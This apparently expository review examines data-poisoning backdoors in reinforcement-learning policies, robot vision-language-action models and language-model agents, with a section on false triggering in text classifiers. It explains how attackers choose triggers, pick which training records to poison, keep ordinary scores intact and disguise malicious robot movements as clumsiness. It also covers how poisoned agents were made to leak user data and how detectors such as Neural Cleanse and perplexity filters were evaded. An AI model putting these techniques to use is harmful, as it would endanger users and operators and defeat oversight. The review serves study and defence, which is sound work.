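# Stealth and false triggering of data-poisoning backdoors in learned policies

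## What is a backdoored policy, and how does poisoned data create one?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. Otherwise the model works as its owner expects. An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the model, by altering some of the examples it learns from or adding a few. This is called data poisoning. Much of the research on it concerns classifiers, which label images or text. A policy is a learned rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. Policies steer simulated cars, move robot arms and, in language-model agents, click through web pages, so a backdoor in a policy changes what the agent does when the trigger appears.

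A backdoor is of little use to an attacker if the policy's owner finds it during testing, or if a harmless object that resembles the trigger activates it at the wrong moment. Defenders can exploit both weaknesses.

### Policies and how they learn

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints, and the policy returns a probability for each possible action, written π(a | o). The agent acts, the world changes, and the next step begins with a new observation. A full run is called an episode. In many settings each action also earns a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The rewards of an episode add up to its return, with later rewards usually counting slightly less. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that accelerates at a red light, where the agent receives a negative reward and changes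 its policy accordingly.

In online reinforcement learning, the agent collects its own training data. It acts, records its observations, actions and rewards, updates the policy to favour actions that led to higher returns, and repeats the process with the new policy. Much of this happens in simulators because trial and error on real hardware is slow and sometimes dangerous. Anyone who interferes early in training also influences the data the agent collects later.

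In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a fixed dataset of observations, actions and rewards that somebody else has collected, and never interacts with the environment. From these records of other policies' behaviour, it has to learn a policy that would earn a high return if deployed. This differs from copying, because a low reward steers the policy away from the recorded action. Gong and colleagues point out that adding a trigger to a record and lowering its reward therefore only makes the recorded action less likely, so an attacker who wants a particular bad action has to pair the trigger with that action and a high reward.

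Behavioural cloning trains a policy without rewards, using demonstrations that pair each observation with the action an expert took. Training raises the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action at every step. Most vision-language-action models learn this way. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes them as pretrained vision-language models fine-tuned into policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They need a lot of data. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, count about 10,000 hours of teleoperated data (a person steers the robot remotely) for the model π0, and 23,000 episodes from community contributors for the smaller SmolVLA. Some developers add reinforcement learning afterwards. The same description fits language-model agents, where the observation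 is a web page or a tool's output and the action is a click or a tool call.

### Two requirements on one policy

The attacker wants a single policy that acts maliciously when the trigger is in the observation and otherwise acts as the normal policy would. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a rule with two cases, and *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) turns the two requirements into quantities to optimise. Let s be an ordinary state of the environment, δ(s) the same state with the trigger added, a⁺ the action the attacker wants, π⁺ the poisoned policy, and π a policy that the same algorithm learned from clean training.

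- Attack success: π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)), the probability of the attacker's action on triggered states, should be as close to 1 as possible on average.
- Attack stealth: |V(π⁺, s) − V(π, s)| should be as close to 0 as possible on average, where V is the return that a policy can expect from state s on the clean task.

When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, no policy matches a target exactly, so the first quantity becomes the action's distance from a⁺. The target can also vary with the state, as in *BAFFLE*, where it is the action that would do the most harm.

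This definition of stealth compares only returns, so two policies that drive quite differently but score alike count as equal. It also ignores whether the poisoned records would look odd to someone reading the data. The first formula covers only the exact trigger. Boisvert's rule divides observations into those with and without the trigger, and the proofs in *SleeperNets* assume that no triggered state occurs naturally. A neural network can learn that boundary only from its training examples, and it may well treat some observations without the trigger as if they had it.

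### What an attacker can reach

A publisher of an offline dataset can change everything in a record. Gong and colleagues altered observations, actions and rewards in 10% of the records for three robot-control tasks and one driving task. Policies trained on the altered data lost an average of 3.4% of their normal performance when the trigger was absent. When it was visible for 5% of an episode's steps, they lost between 47% and 65%, depending on the task. *CS-GBA* (2026) assumes an attacker who can make the same kinds of changes to at most 5% of transitions (single steps) and cannot influence the training procedure.

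Online learning has no published file to tamper with, so the attacker has to get into the training loop. *SleeperNets* assumes an attacker with access to the training machine, who waits for each episode to finish and then edits some of the observations and rewards. The attack worked with less than 0.05% of observations poisoned. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes much less access. The attacker only supplies the simulator, and the victim computes rewards separately, where the attacker can neither see nor change them. The simulator occasionally shows the trigger. If the agent then takes any action other than the target action, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a while. This nearly always earns a poor return, so the agent learns to take the target action. The backdoor carried over to a physical robot.

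For robots that learn from demonstrations, an obvious potential attacker is someone who contributes training data. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, added three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones and fine-tuned SmolVLA to pick up a brick and place it on a target. With ordinary instructions, the real arm succeeded about half the time, the same as without poisoning. With a trigger word in the instruction, it never succeeded and settled into a fixed pose. A single poisoned episode cut success with the trigger to 6.7%, but the poison did not cause all of that drop. The trigger word also lowered the clean model's success to 27.8%, presumably because the word was not in its training data. The LeRobot community collection, a shared pool of such recordings, held 22,900 episodes, and the same proportion of poisoned episodes there would be about 230. Bühler and Schutera leave open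 whether so few would be enough at that scale.

Some attackers change even less. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, consider a firm that sells teleoperated recordings and can make only imperceptible changes to the video frames. The recordings show safe behaviour and would train a safe policy. The harm arises when a customer feeds them to a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, to generate extra training data. The team used this method to produce a working backdoor in a reinforcement-learning policy and a proof of concept for vision-language-action models. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), the attacker replaces only the recorded next state, perhaps through a compromised logging service, and leaves the state, action and reward intact. That attacker aims to lower the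 return in general, so this is poisoning without a backdoor.

The reward used to train a language model often comes from people. Annotators rank responses, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning optimises the language model against that reward model. *RLHFPoison* (2023) demonstrated that misleading rankings distort the reward. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), poisoning 0.5% of the annotations corrupted the reward model, but the backdoor persisted through reinforcement learning only at higher and probably impractical poisoning rates. Boisvert and colleagues examine three other ways to backdoor an agent: through a supplier of recorded agent sessions, through a provider of an already backdoored base model, and through a web page with hidden instructions that mislead one agent while it collects training data for another.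 All three worked, and a small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential user information in over 80% of tasks.

A backdoor attack requires access at training time and someone to present the trigger later. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, study a small wheeled robot that navigates by camera and lidar (a laser range finder). An attacker can lay a printed patch on the floor for the camera to see, but cannot control the lidar readings that the policy receives at the same time. Three earlier attacks, including *SleeperNets*, had success rates between 21% and 57% in this setting. A new attack designed for the problem reached 83.5%. The policy it poisoned succeeded on the clean task 89.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for an unpoisoned policy. The new attack's inventors ran the comparison, but it is still a reason to treat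 success rates from simulation with some caution.

### A worked example: poisoning a driving game

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the simplest case. In the game Car Racing, a policy sees the track as a small colour image and picks one of five actions: gas, brake, left, right or nothing. The policy is an ordinary image network trained to copy demonstrations from a separate program that had already learned the game by reinforcement learning.

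The attacker in this study stamps a small red square in the corner of some frames in which the demonstrator pressed the gas. The recorded action is left unchanged, and it was the right one for that stretch of road. During training, the network can predict "gas" on those frames from the road, which looks different every time, or from the square, which is always the same. The square is by far the easier cue, so the network learns to associate it with gas. The attacker can later add the square to a frame where gas is the wrong choice.

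Kalra and colleagues varied the share of stamped gas frames from none to all. At each level, they trained five policies from different random starting points and tested each in ten episodes. Stamping 5% of the gas frames, or 2.31% of all frames in the dataset, raised the rate at which the square produced the gas action from chance to about 100%. The rate stayed there at every higher level.

The ordinary reward hardly changed. In a second comparison, over ten seeds, policies trained on clean data averaged 841 points and policies trained on the poisoned data averaged 839, a difference within the noise. The attack success rate was 96.5%, but that figure means little without knowing how often the target action would have occurred anyway. The baseline for comparison is 30.8%, the rate of gas in the condition without a patch. Gas is a common action in this game, and the two poisoning rates imply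 that it accounts for about 46% of the frames.

Reward fell only once the attacker had stamped the red square on more than 70 to 80% of the gas frames, and it collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A simpler explanation may be that when every gas frame carries the square, the network never sees a clean image paired with gas, so the car learns to accelerate only when it sees a square. Either way, an attacker has no reason to poison that many frames, and at lower levels an owner who checked only the score would have noticed nothing.

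The study used one game and one small network, with a trigger pasted digitally into the image. It shows that a small amount of poisoned data can be enough to backdoor a policy, but the particular percentage should not be applied to a household robot.

### Why a policy differs from a classifier

A classifier labels each input once, so if a trigger flips the label 96% of the time, that rate roughly describes the damage. A policy makes many decisions within an episode, and the same success rate per decision can lead to anything from a minor deviation to complete failure.

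Kalra and colleagues tested this. They allowed themselves 100 triggered frames and ran 100 rollouts under each condition. With no trigger, the poisoned policy scored 833. With the red square shown at random moments it scored 795, a drop that an owner might attribute to chance. With the same number of triggers at chosen moments the average was −4,732, though with a large standard error of 1,179. They chose frames where the policy gave nearly all its probability to a single action other than gas. Those tend to be places where only one action will do, such as a sharp bend, whereas pressing the gas on a straight road is harmless. (In their closing discussion they refer to states of high uncertainty, which is the opposite of what their method selects.)

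The damage grows because the policy's actions change what it sees next. A car that accelerates through a bend ends up on the grass, where the demonstrator never went, so the policy has no examples of how to get back. Its next action is probably wrong too, even if the trigger is gone. Gong and colleagues found a similar effect in their four tasks. For the same total number of triggered steps, one continuous appearance of the trigger hurt performance more than scattered appearances did.

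The same feedback makes precise control difficult. Freezing an arm takes one repeated command, but making it fetch the wrong object requires it to approach, grasp, carry and place that object while responding to new observations throughout. Huang, Chen and colleagues attempted this kind of control in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), with 1% of demonstrations poisoned. On one set of simulated tasks, their method completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials, compared with 7.6% and 14.8% for two earlier attacks. Success on clean tasks was 95.2%, compared with a published 97.6% for the unpoisoned model. But their attacker also runs the fine-tuning, with separate updates for clean and poisoned data, which someone who only uploads demonstrations cannot do. Such a contributor would currently seem to find it much easier to stop a robot than to redirect it.

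Wrong actions are also harder to identify than wrong image labels, because several actions may be acceptable in the same situation. A robot can often reach for a cup from the left or the right, and some vision-language-action models explicitly represent several good options at once. A defender therefore cannot conclude from an unexpected movement that something is wrong. For language-model agents, Boisvert and colleagues note that the harm in an action is often apparent only in context, since sending data to an outside server may be what the user asked for. Many robot policies also commit to a chunk of several future actions after each observation. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the interval before the next observation as a blind spot, during which the robot continues with actions it has already chosen.

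## How can poisoned training data and its trigger be made hard to notice?

A backdoor can be discovered at several points between the dataset and the working robot. Someone may read through the training data before using it, someone will almost certainly test the trained policy, and an operator may watch it at work. A program may also search for signs of tampering at any of these stages. An attack can easily pass one of these checks and fail another, so calling it stealthy means little without specifying which checks it passes.

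### Four audiences

A person inspecting the data sees individual records, each containing an image or a row of sensor readings, the action taken, and, in reinforcement learning, a reward. Whether they notice the poisoning depends on how many records the attacker changed and whether a changed record looks wrong.

A person testing the trained policy usually sees only its behaviour and its score on the ordinary task. The attacker therefore needs the poisoning to leave that score unchanged. The trigger also has to be absent from the test episodes, because a policy that suddenly drives into an obstacle will arouse suspicion even if its average score is good.

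An operator watching the robot and its surroundings may notice an odd sticker on the floor or a jerky or senseless movement. Activation without the trigger is a particular risk for the attacker during deployment, because the policy encounters far more situations than in any test.

An automated detector can compare quantities that no person would look at, such as the network's internal activity for each training record. A program may easily find a trigger that looks natural to people, or miss one that people would notice.

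### Changing fewer records

In 2022, Gong and colleagues' BAFFLE attack altered 10% of the records in their offline datasets. Two 2024 attacks on online learning altered a much smaller share of the training data. *BadRL*, by Cui, Han and colleagues, altered 0.003% of training steps, and SleeperNets worked with less than 0.05% of observations altered.

A low poisoning rate mainly helps the attacker against a person who inspects the data by hand. Suppose the inspector draws records at random and recognises a poisoned one on sight. At a poisoning rate p, a sample of n records contains no poisoned ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the inspector has to read about 3/p records for a 95% chance of catching at least one. That is 29 records at 10%, about 6,000 at 0.05% and about 100,000 at 0.003%. A low rate protects the attacker much less against a program that checks every record, and it hardly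 matters if the altered records look normal anyway.

Attackers can manage with few records because some influence training much more than others. *CS-GBA* estimates this influence with a network Q(s, a), which predicts the return that follows from taking action a in state s. Each record supplies a check on that prediction, and the size of the mismatch is called the temporal-difference error:

|r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|

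Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ possible in s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. When the error is near zero, the network already predicts the recorded outcome, so training on that record changes little. A large error changes the estimate a lot, and the change spreads to earlier states whose values depend on it. The attack ranks the clean records by this error and alters only the top 5%.

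Choosing which records to poison by rank rather than at random made a large difference in some conditions. When the trigger appeared on every tenth step, the poisoned policy's return on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, fell to 452 with records chosen by rank and to 2,972 with the same number chosen at random. On the one-legged Hopper, the returns were 33 and 1,031. When the trigger appeared on every twentieth step, most of the difference disappeared, with returns of 3,166 and 3,290 on Walker2d.

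Huang and colleagues use a related quantity, the advantage, in DGBA, their floor-patch attack on a real robot. An action's advantage is the return that followed it minus the return the network predicted from that state. DGBA poisons the steps where the advantage is furthest from zero. When steps were chosen at random instead, attack success on the robot fell from 83.5% to 51.6%. An inspector with limited time might likewise do well to start with the most influential records.

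Poisoning less data also helps the policy pass testing, because heavier poisoning can reduce its ordinary performance. When *CS-GBA* doubled its poisoning rate to 10%, the ordinary return dropped from 1,941 to 937 on Hopper and from 3,430 to 2,382 on Walker2d, but barely changed on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. On the physical robot, Huang and colleagues found that tripling the rate to 15% raised attack success by only six percentage points and lowered success on the ordinary task from 89.1% to 81.6%.

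### Why the rates do not form a ranking

BAFFLE and CS-GBA both measure the poisoning rate as a share of single steps in a fixed dataset, so the drop from 10% in BAFFLE to 5% in CS-GBA is a real reduction. The other published rates have different denominators.

BadRL poisons 0.003% of all steps in an online training run, which would be 300 steps in a run of ten million. DGBA poisons 5% of the steps in each batch that the robot collects during a second round of training, after it has learned to navigate. The vision-language-action attack *FlowHijack* poisons 10% of demonstrations, or five of the 50 available for each task. Even one poisoned demonstration per task would be 2%, so an attack on a dataset of that size could not get as low as BadRL's rate.

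Some poisoning rates also exclude part of the tampering. Daze, the malicious-simulator attack by Rathbun and colleagues, shows the trigger on 1% of steps in its robot-control tasks and 0.3% in its Atari games. These rates don't count the random actions that follow when the agent ignores the trigger, which affect another 0.3% of steps in Hopper and up to 0.23% in the Atari games. The total share of affected steps in the Atari games can therefore be nearly double the stated rate.

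The 2026 rates are mostly higher than those from 2024, but the newer attacks use different kinds of data and have different access to training, so the higher rates don't mean these attacks are worse.

### Believable actions and rewards

An altered record has to change what the policy learns, which limits how normal it can look. For the BAFFLE attack, Gong and colleagues trained a second policy to earn the lowest possible return, then paired its actions with the trigger and a high reward. Someone reading the data carefully might notice a car earning a high reward for leaving its lane. If the reward follows a known formula, a program could recalculate it for every record and list the mismatches.

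*CS-GBA* also falsifies rewards, but its actions stay closer to normal. It shifts a recorded action slightly in the direction that lowers the predicted return fastest. The shift is small mainly because many offline learning methods are conservative, meaning that they avoid actions the dataset rarely shows in similar states, since there is little evidence of where those actions lead. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), one of the three methods that CS-GBA attacks, lowers the estimated value of such actions, which would cancel much of the benefit of a false reward. A slightly altered action largely avoids this penalty and also looks less odd to someone inspecting the data.

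In Hopper, replacing these small changes with BAFFLE-style worst actions cut the ordinary return from 1,941 to 997. In Walker2d, the worst actions did less damage than the small changes when the trigger appeared on every tenth step or in short bursts, but somewhat more when it appeared on every twentieth or fiftieth step. In Half Cheetah, with the trigger on every tenth step, the worst actions did more damage, reducing the return to 2,281, compared with 2,873 for the small changes. The small, plausible changes therefore preserved the ordinary return better but were not always more harmful.

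The Car Racing attack by Kalra and colleagues did not need wrong actions or false rewards, so the red square was the only thing in the dataset that a reader could object to. However, such an attack can teach only an action that the demonstrators already take somewhere.

In Daze, the victim calculates the rewards from what happened in the simulator, so checking that calculation would find nothing wrong. If the agent ignores the trigger, however, the log shows the actions it chose followed by the results of random ones. If the agent obeys the trigger, the simulator returns the same scene without the trigger and does not advance the simulation. Replaying the log in a trustworthy simulator should reveal both irregularities.

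Rathbun and colleagues expect an attacker to disguise malicious changes to a simulator as domain randomisation, the common practice of varying a simulator's appearance and physics so that a policy will cope with the real world. They also note that some defences need clean data for comparison, which a victim of a malicious simulator does not have. For now, they advise using simulators whose code the user can inspect, though they do not consider inspection infallible.

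DGBA also leaves the reward function unchanged. Instead, a separate training step pushes the policy directly towards the attacker's chosen movement whenever the patch is visible. Someone who only contributes data cannot add this step, so DGBA is better evidence of what a malicious trainer can hide than of what a poisoned dataset can do.

### Triggers that could be there anyway

*Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of trigger for deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with neural networks. An out-of-distribution trigger, such as an artificial pixel pattern, is a valid input that the environment would not normally produce. Networks learn it easily and a tester is unlikely to come across it, but the attacker may need access to the camera feed to insert it. An in-distribution trigger is an input that the environment could produce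 by itself. An attacker can create one with ordinary objects, and an observer has little reason to find it strange.

The team built in-distribution triggers in three simulated environments. In Randomized LavaWorld, an agent moves across a grid with ten scattered lava squares, and the trigger is five of them arranged in a cross. In Colorful Memory, the trigger is a pattern of wall colours. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, the trigger is two moving obstacles that keep fixed positions relative to a small vehicle. A fourth environment, plain LavaWorld, has an artificial trigger that changes the numbers in the agent's observation.

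All four backdoors worked, but some were hard to train into the policy. The team counted a training run as successful if the policy followed the trigger in at least 95% of tests. In Randomized LavaWorld, only 99 of 741 runs (13.4%) met this threshold, compared with 239 of 240 in Safety Gymnasium. The artificial trigger in plain LavaWorld succeeded in only 53.8% of runs, so naturalness alone does not explain the difficulty. The attacker also poisoned two of every ten training environments and changed the rewards in them, so the training data remained conspicuous despite the inconspicuous trigger.

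The attacker has to choose a pattern that is possible but rare. In Colorful Memory, each wall square takes one of six colours at random, so a three-square trigger is one of 6³ = 216 possible patterns. If all colours are equally likely, a tester would see the exact trigger about once in 216 episodes, or four or five times in a test of 1,000. With nine squares there are about ten million possible patterns, and the tester would almost never see the trigger.

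Partial matches are much more common. Of the 216 three-square patterns, 15 differ from the trigger in only one square, so one of these would appear in about 7% of episodes. Ashcraft and colleagues found that poisoned agents often misbehaved without the trigger, particularly when the wall resembled it. They reduced the problem by adding training environments that paired near-matches with the normal rewards. With a nine-square trigger, a wall that differs from it in at most two squares should appear only about once in 10,000 episodes. If policies with nine-square triggers also misfired often, they must have been responding to a much looser resemblance.

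Positions in Safety Gymnasium are continuous, so an exact arrangement of obstacles will almost never recur by chance. A useful backdoor therefore has to activate on a range of similar arrangements, which can occur by chance.

*CS-GBA* offers indirect evidence that a trigger can be too similar to normal data. BAFFLE's trigger for robot-control tasks sets sensor readings to their median, a value that robots often pass through in normal operation. When CS-GBA used this trigger on Hopper, the ordinary return fell to 978, about half the 1,941 achieved with CS-GBA's own trigger. The paper attributes this to the policy confusing normal states with triggered ones. That explanation fits the result, but nobody measured how often the confusion happened, and the loss was far smaller in the other two tasks.

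CS-GBA's trigger sets one sensor's reading to a high but possible value and leaves related sensors' readings unchanged. For example, the data might show a deeply bent knee alongside readings typical of a straight leg. Each reading would pass a range check, and only the combination would be unusual.

The paper also describes the trigger as preserving each sensor's distribution. This is hard to reconcile with the method, which writes the same number into 5% of the records. A histogram of a continuous measurement would show a spike at that value. A program that learned how the sensors normally vary together might also find the records, but the paper tested neither approach.

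A physical trigger also has to work from different angles and in different light. Huang and colleagues train a generator to produce many floor patches, and they vary the patches' size, brightness and visibility. The policy learns to react to the whole family, and the attacker prints one member of it. With a single fixed pattern, the attack succeeded on the robot 43.4% of the time, about half the full method's rate. But the policy may also react to a floor tile or a piece of litter that looks similar to the patches. The paper reports no test with other floor markings.

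### Harm that looks like clumsiness

An operator who misses the trigger may still notice the behavior it causes. In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to hide both. Their triggers include an overturned cup, an open drawer and a potted plant in the background. They attack π0, a vision-language-action model that produces each short sequence of actions by refining random noise in steps. The attacker controls both the data and the fine-tuning, then publishes the model.

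The attack corrupts only the early refinement steps, which set the general direction, and leaves the later smoothing intact. In the subtler of its two versions, the attacker's target is the correct movement plus a small constant offset. The arm approaches the object as usual but closes its gripper slightly beside it and fails, which an operator might well blame on calibration.

An added term in the training objective keeps the malicious movement at a normal speed. When the task was to move a bowl to a plate, for example, the robot's hand reached about three times its usual peak speed without this term. With it, the speed curve resembled that of a normal movement. Attack success was almost the same either way.

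The harm an attacker chooses also affects how well a simple safety check works. An and colleagues tried rejecting any movement that ended more than ten centimetres from where it should. The check cut the success rate of the attack that locks the arm in a fixed pose from 100% to 17.8%, but the attack that adds the small offset still succeeded in 82.2% of cases.

Across four sets of simulated tasks, the offset version reached success rates of 64.4% to 100% with the object triggers and 66.7% to 100% with the background triggers. Ordinary task success changed by between −3.4 and +2.0 percentage points. BadVLA, an earlier attack that the team adapted to π0, reached only 11.2% and 13.4% with the object triggers on two of the four sets. The team attributes this to BadVLA forcing the model to represent triggered and clean images very differently, which is difficult when they differ only in which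 way up a cup is.

The success figures need some care because the paper defines attack success as the share of tasks that fail with the trigger present, including those that would have failed anyway. On the hardest set, the unpoisoned model already failed 14.8% of tasks. The team also tested ten tasks on a real robot arm and reports consistent failures with the trigger, but gives no rates.

### Keeping the ordinary score

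The timing of poisoning affects how well a policy performs its normal job. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *TooBadRL* that a Hopper policy poisoned from the first training step learned the backdoor quickly, but its normal performance stayed near zero throughout. Their attack therefore waits until the policy's score has levelled off. It then picks the sensor reading that most influences the policy's actions and searches for the most effective value to give it. During the rest of training, it adjusts the poisoning rate, showing the trigger more often if the backdoor is weak and less often if normal performance suffers.

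Over nine tasks and three learning algorithms, the average attack success rate per task ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. Normal performance ranged from 0.73 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is the best score observed for that task. The main comparison contains no unpoisoned policies, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the attack and how much from weaker learning algorithms. (The higher "attack success rates" in the paper's introduction are combined scores that also include normal performance.)

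The table gives results for three attacks from 2026. The CS-GBA rows show the return of CQL-trained policies when the trigger appears on every tenth step. The Daze figure is the share of triggered states in which the action comes close to the attacker's target. The DGBA figure is the share of trials in which the physical robot carried out the target behaviour. PPO and TRPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms.

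| Attack | Task | With the trigger | Ordinary task, poisoned policy | Ordinary task, unpoisoned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CS-GBA* | Walker2d | return 452 | return 3,430 | not reported |
| *CS-GBA* | Half Cheetah | return 2,873 | return 4,726 | not reported |
| *CS-GBA* | Hopper | return 33 | return 1,941 | return about 2,000 |
| Daze, Rathbun and colleagues | Half Cheetah | 92.4% success | return 1,628 | return 1,736 |
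| Daze, Rathbun and colleagues | Hopper | 94.1% success | return 2,322 | return 2,085 |
| Daze, Rathbun and colleagues | Reacher (robot arm) | 98.5% success | return −5.1 | return −5.4 |
| DGBA, Huang and colleagues | TurtleBot3, PPO | 83.5% success | 89.1% reach the goal | 91.1% reach the goal |
| DGBA, Huang and colleagues | TurtleBot3, TRPO | 76.3% success | 90.7% reach the goal | 93.4% reach the goal |

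CS-GBA reports only returns, not attack success rates. A false sensor reading can lower the return even without a backdoor. The experiment with randomly chosen records is a partial control because it used the same trigger. Its return on Walker2d stayed at 2,972, so the false reading alone cannot explain a fall to 452. Short bursts of the trigger did much less harm in Half Cheetah, where the return never fell below 4,371.

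A small average loss in performance can hide a large loss on one task. Gong and colleagues reported that BAFFLE reduced performance on ordinary tasks by an average of 3.4%. But *CS-GBA* reports an ordinary return of 951 for BAFFLE on Hopper with CQL, less than half the normal level and low enough that any competent tester would have rejected the policy.

In four Atari games, Daze reached success rates of 97.6% to 99.9%, and ordinary scores ranged from 6% below to 26% above those of unpoisoned policies. Rathbun and colleagues also trained policies for two physical robots, one crossing an intersection and one delivering a ball to a table. Daze reached success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% on these tasks in simulation. For the real robots, they reported only demonstrations and speed measurements, which show that the backdoor can work on hardware but not how reliably.

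### What the claims of stealth rest on

All of these papers treat a nearly normal score on the ordinary task as evidence of stealth. Such a score is evidence of stealth against only one of the four audiences, the person testing the policy, and only if that person looks just at averages.

There is less evidence on whether human observers or data filters would notice the poisoning. An and colleagues consider their triggers exceptionally hard to detect by eye but report no tests with human observers. *CS-GBA* says its trigger bypasses anomaly filters, but its experiments show only that conservative learning algorithms still learn the backdoor. Gong and colleagues did test data filters against BAFFLE, and the filters performed poorly.

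Li and colleagues tested TooBadRL in four tasks against Neural Cleanse, a program that searches a trained network for hidden triggers, and Neural Cleanse found none. This is weak evidence that the optimised triggers are unusually well hidden because, as Ashcraft and colleagues note, Neural Cleanse had already failed on TrojDRL, an early reinforcement-learning backdoor with a simple fixed trigger.

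The largest gap concerns whether a backdoor activates without its trigger. An ordinary test can reveal this only if the benchmark happens to contain something that resembles the trigger. In Daze's simulated robot-control tasks, the trigger is an artificial flag added to the observation, so nothing in a normal episode resembles it. Its Atari trigger is a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen, which is unlikely to appear there by accident. Good ordinary scores in those tasks therefore provide almost no evidence of how the policy would respond to a look-alike.

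Averages also hide rare events. If a backdoor misfires in one ordinary episode out of 200 and reduces that episode's return to zero, the mean return falls by only about half a percent. In the Half Cheetah experiments of Rathbun and colleagues, the standard deviation for unpoisoned policies was more than 5% of the mean, so the loss would be lost in the normal variation. An operator who saw the robot crash would still notice the failure.

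In one direct test of near-misses in FlowHijack, An and colleagues replaced the overturned cup with an upright cup or one lying on its side on one set of tasks. The backdoored policy failed about 10% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the overturned cup. They present this as proof that the backdoor is highly specific. But on the standard version of those tasks, the policies with this backdoor failed only 2% to 6% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. The extra failures could be false activations, or the cup may have been in the way. Running the unpoisoned model with the same cups would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

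## How often does a backdoor fire without its trigger, and how is that measured?

A backdoor's false activation rate is how often its behaviour appears without the true trigger. Judging the 10% failure rate with other cups in the FlowHijack experiment requires knowing how often a clean policy fails with the same cups and how often such cups appear. Few studies measure both, and published false activation rates range from 0.1% to 100%.

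### Why part of a trigger can be enough

To learn a backdoor, a network has to separate poisoned examples from clean ones, and training reinforces any feature that does so. In the driving game used by Kalra and colleagues, the poisoned frames had a red square in one corner. A network can fit those frames by responding to the whole square, to half of it, or to anything red in that corner. No training frame pairs half a square with a normal action, so training doesn't correct the broader rules. The attacker has to test the network to find out which rule it learned.

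Attackers also tend to choose bold triggers, because networks learn them quickly. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *BELT* that a bold pattern remains recognisable when distorted, which makes the backdoor reliable but also allows many approximate versions of the trigger, called fuzzy triggers, to activate it. Attackers who use physical triggers need some of these, but they have little control over how much distortion the backdoor tolerates.

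Backdoors triggered by events, like those triggered by images, can also fire on inputs that resemble the trigger. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, poisoned the training data of simulated cars so that a car would swerve left when two others passed it at the same moment, one on each side. The poisoned cars also swerved when only one car passed. The policy's input is a list of laser-measured distances, which is very similar whether one car passes or two. The intended trigger was cars passing at 60 mph, but speeds from 25 to 80 mph could also set it off.

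### Fragments of a sentence

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, measured false triggering in text classifiers. They poisoned film reviews by inserting a harmless sentence about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema the weekend before. They then trained BERT, a language model often used for classification, to label reviews as positive or negative. The poisoned classifier labelled 93.41% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 93.46% for a clean one, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

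The full sentence produced the attacker's label 95.97% of the time. Shortened versions did so 94.41% of the time when they mentioned only the friends, 92.65% when they mentioned only the weekend, and 39.59% when they mentioned only the cinema. All three versions begin with the same words, so the opening alone cannot explain the high rates. Honest reviewers write sentences like these, and some would notice that the system had misread their review.

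Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the network's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the summary that the classifier reads. In the poisoned model, the weights in the last layer were concentrated on the trigger sentence, and their sum was still large when only a fragment was present. The researchers suggest that the backdoor activates once enough of the trigger words are present. That fits the results, but attention weights are fairly weak evidence of what causes an output, and the experiment with fragments is more convincing.

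The study introduced a measure, the false triggered rate (FTR), for a fragment S of a trigger T:

FTR(S) = inputs that get the target label once S is inserted ÷ all inputs tested

The test uses only inputs whose correct label is not the target. FTR(T) is the average of FTR(S) over the fragments people would plausibly write. Yang and colleagues approximated this average with five fragments for each trigger. They inserted the fragments themselves because a test set may contain very few natural examples, and because relying on those examples would have meant scoring each fragment on different reviews.

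For sentence triggers, the average false-trigger rate was between 55% and 72% on three sets of reviews, and 88% and 99% on two sets of toxic-language data. After further training on clean data, the rates in three tests were still 49%, 72% and 88%.

An FTR of 64% applies only to reviews that contain a fragment, not to all reviews. The rate that users experience is roughly the share of inputs containing a fragment multiplied by the rate at which that fragment activates the backdoor. If one review in 500 mentioned friends in the right way, that fragment would cause a false activation in about 0.19% of reviews. The FTR covers only the second factor, and the first varies between deployments.

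The same paper defines a detection success rate, which measures how often a filter finds the trigger in a text. The filter deletes each word in turn and calculates the perplexity of the remaining text, a measure of how improbable it is under a language model. Removing a word that doesn't belong lowers the perplexity sharply. The filter flags the 10% of words whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity, and it succeeds if the trigger is among them. If the trigger is a sentence, the filter must flag more than half of its words.

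The filter found single rare-word triggers in 98% to nearly 100% of reviews and in about 70% of the toxic-language texts, but it found sentence triggers in at most 1.2%. An attacker therefore had to choose between an odd word that no user would type but a filter would catch, and a natural sentence whose fragments would activate the backdoor. Training on look-alike inputs greatly reduces this trade-off. The filter's high detection rates come with many false alarms, because it flags a tenth of the words in every text, poisoned or not, which is about 23 words in a typical film review.

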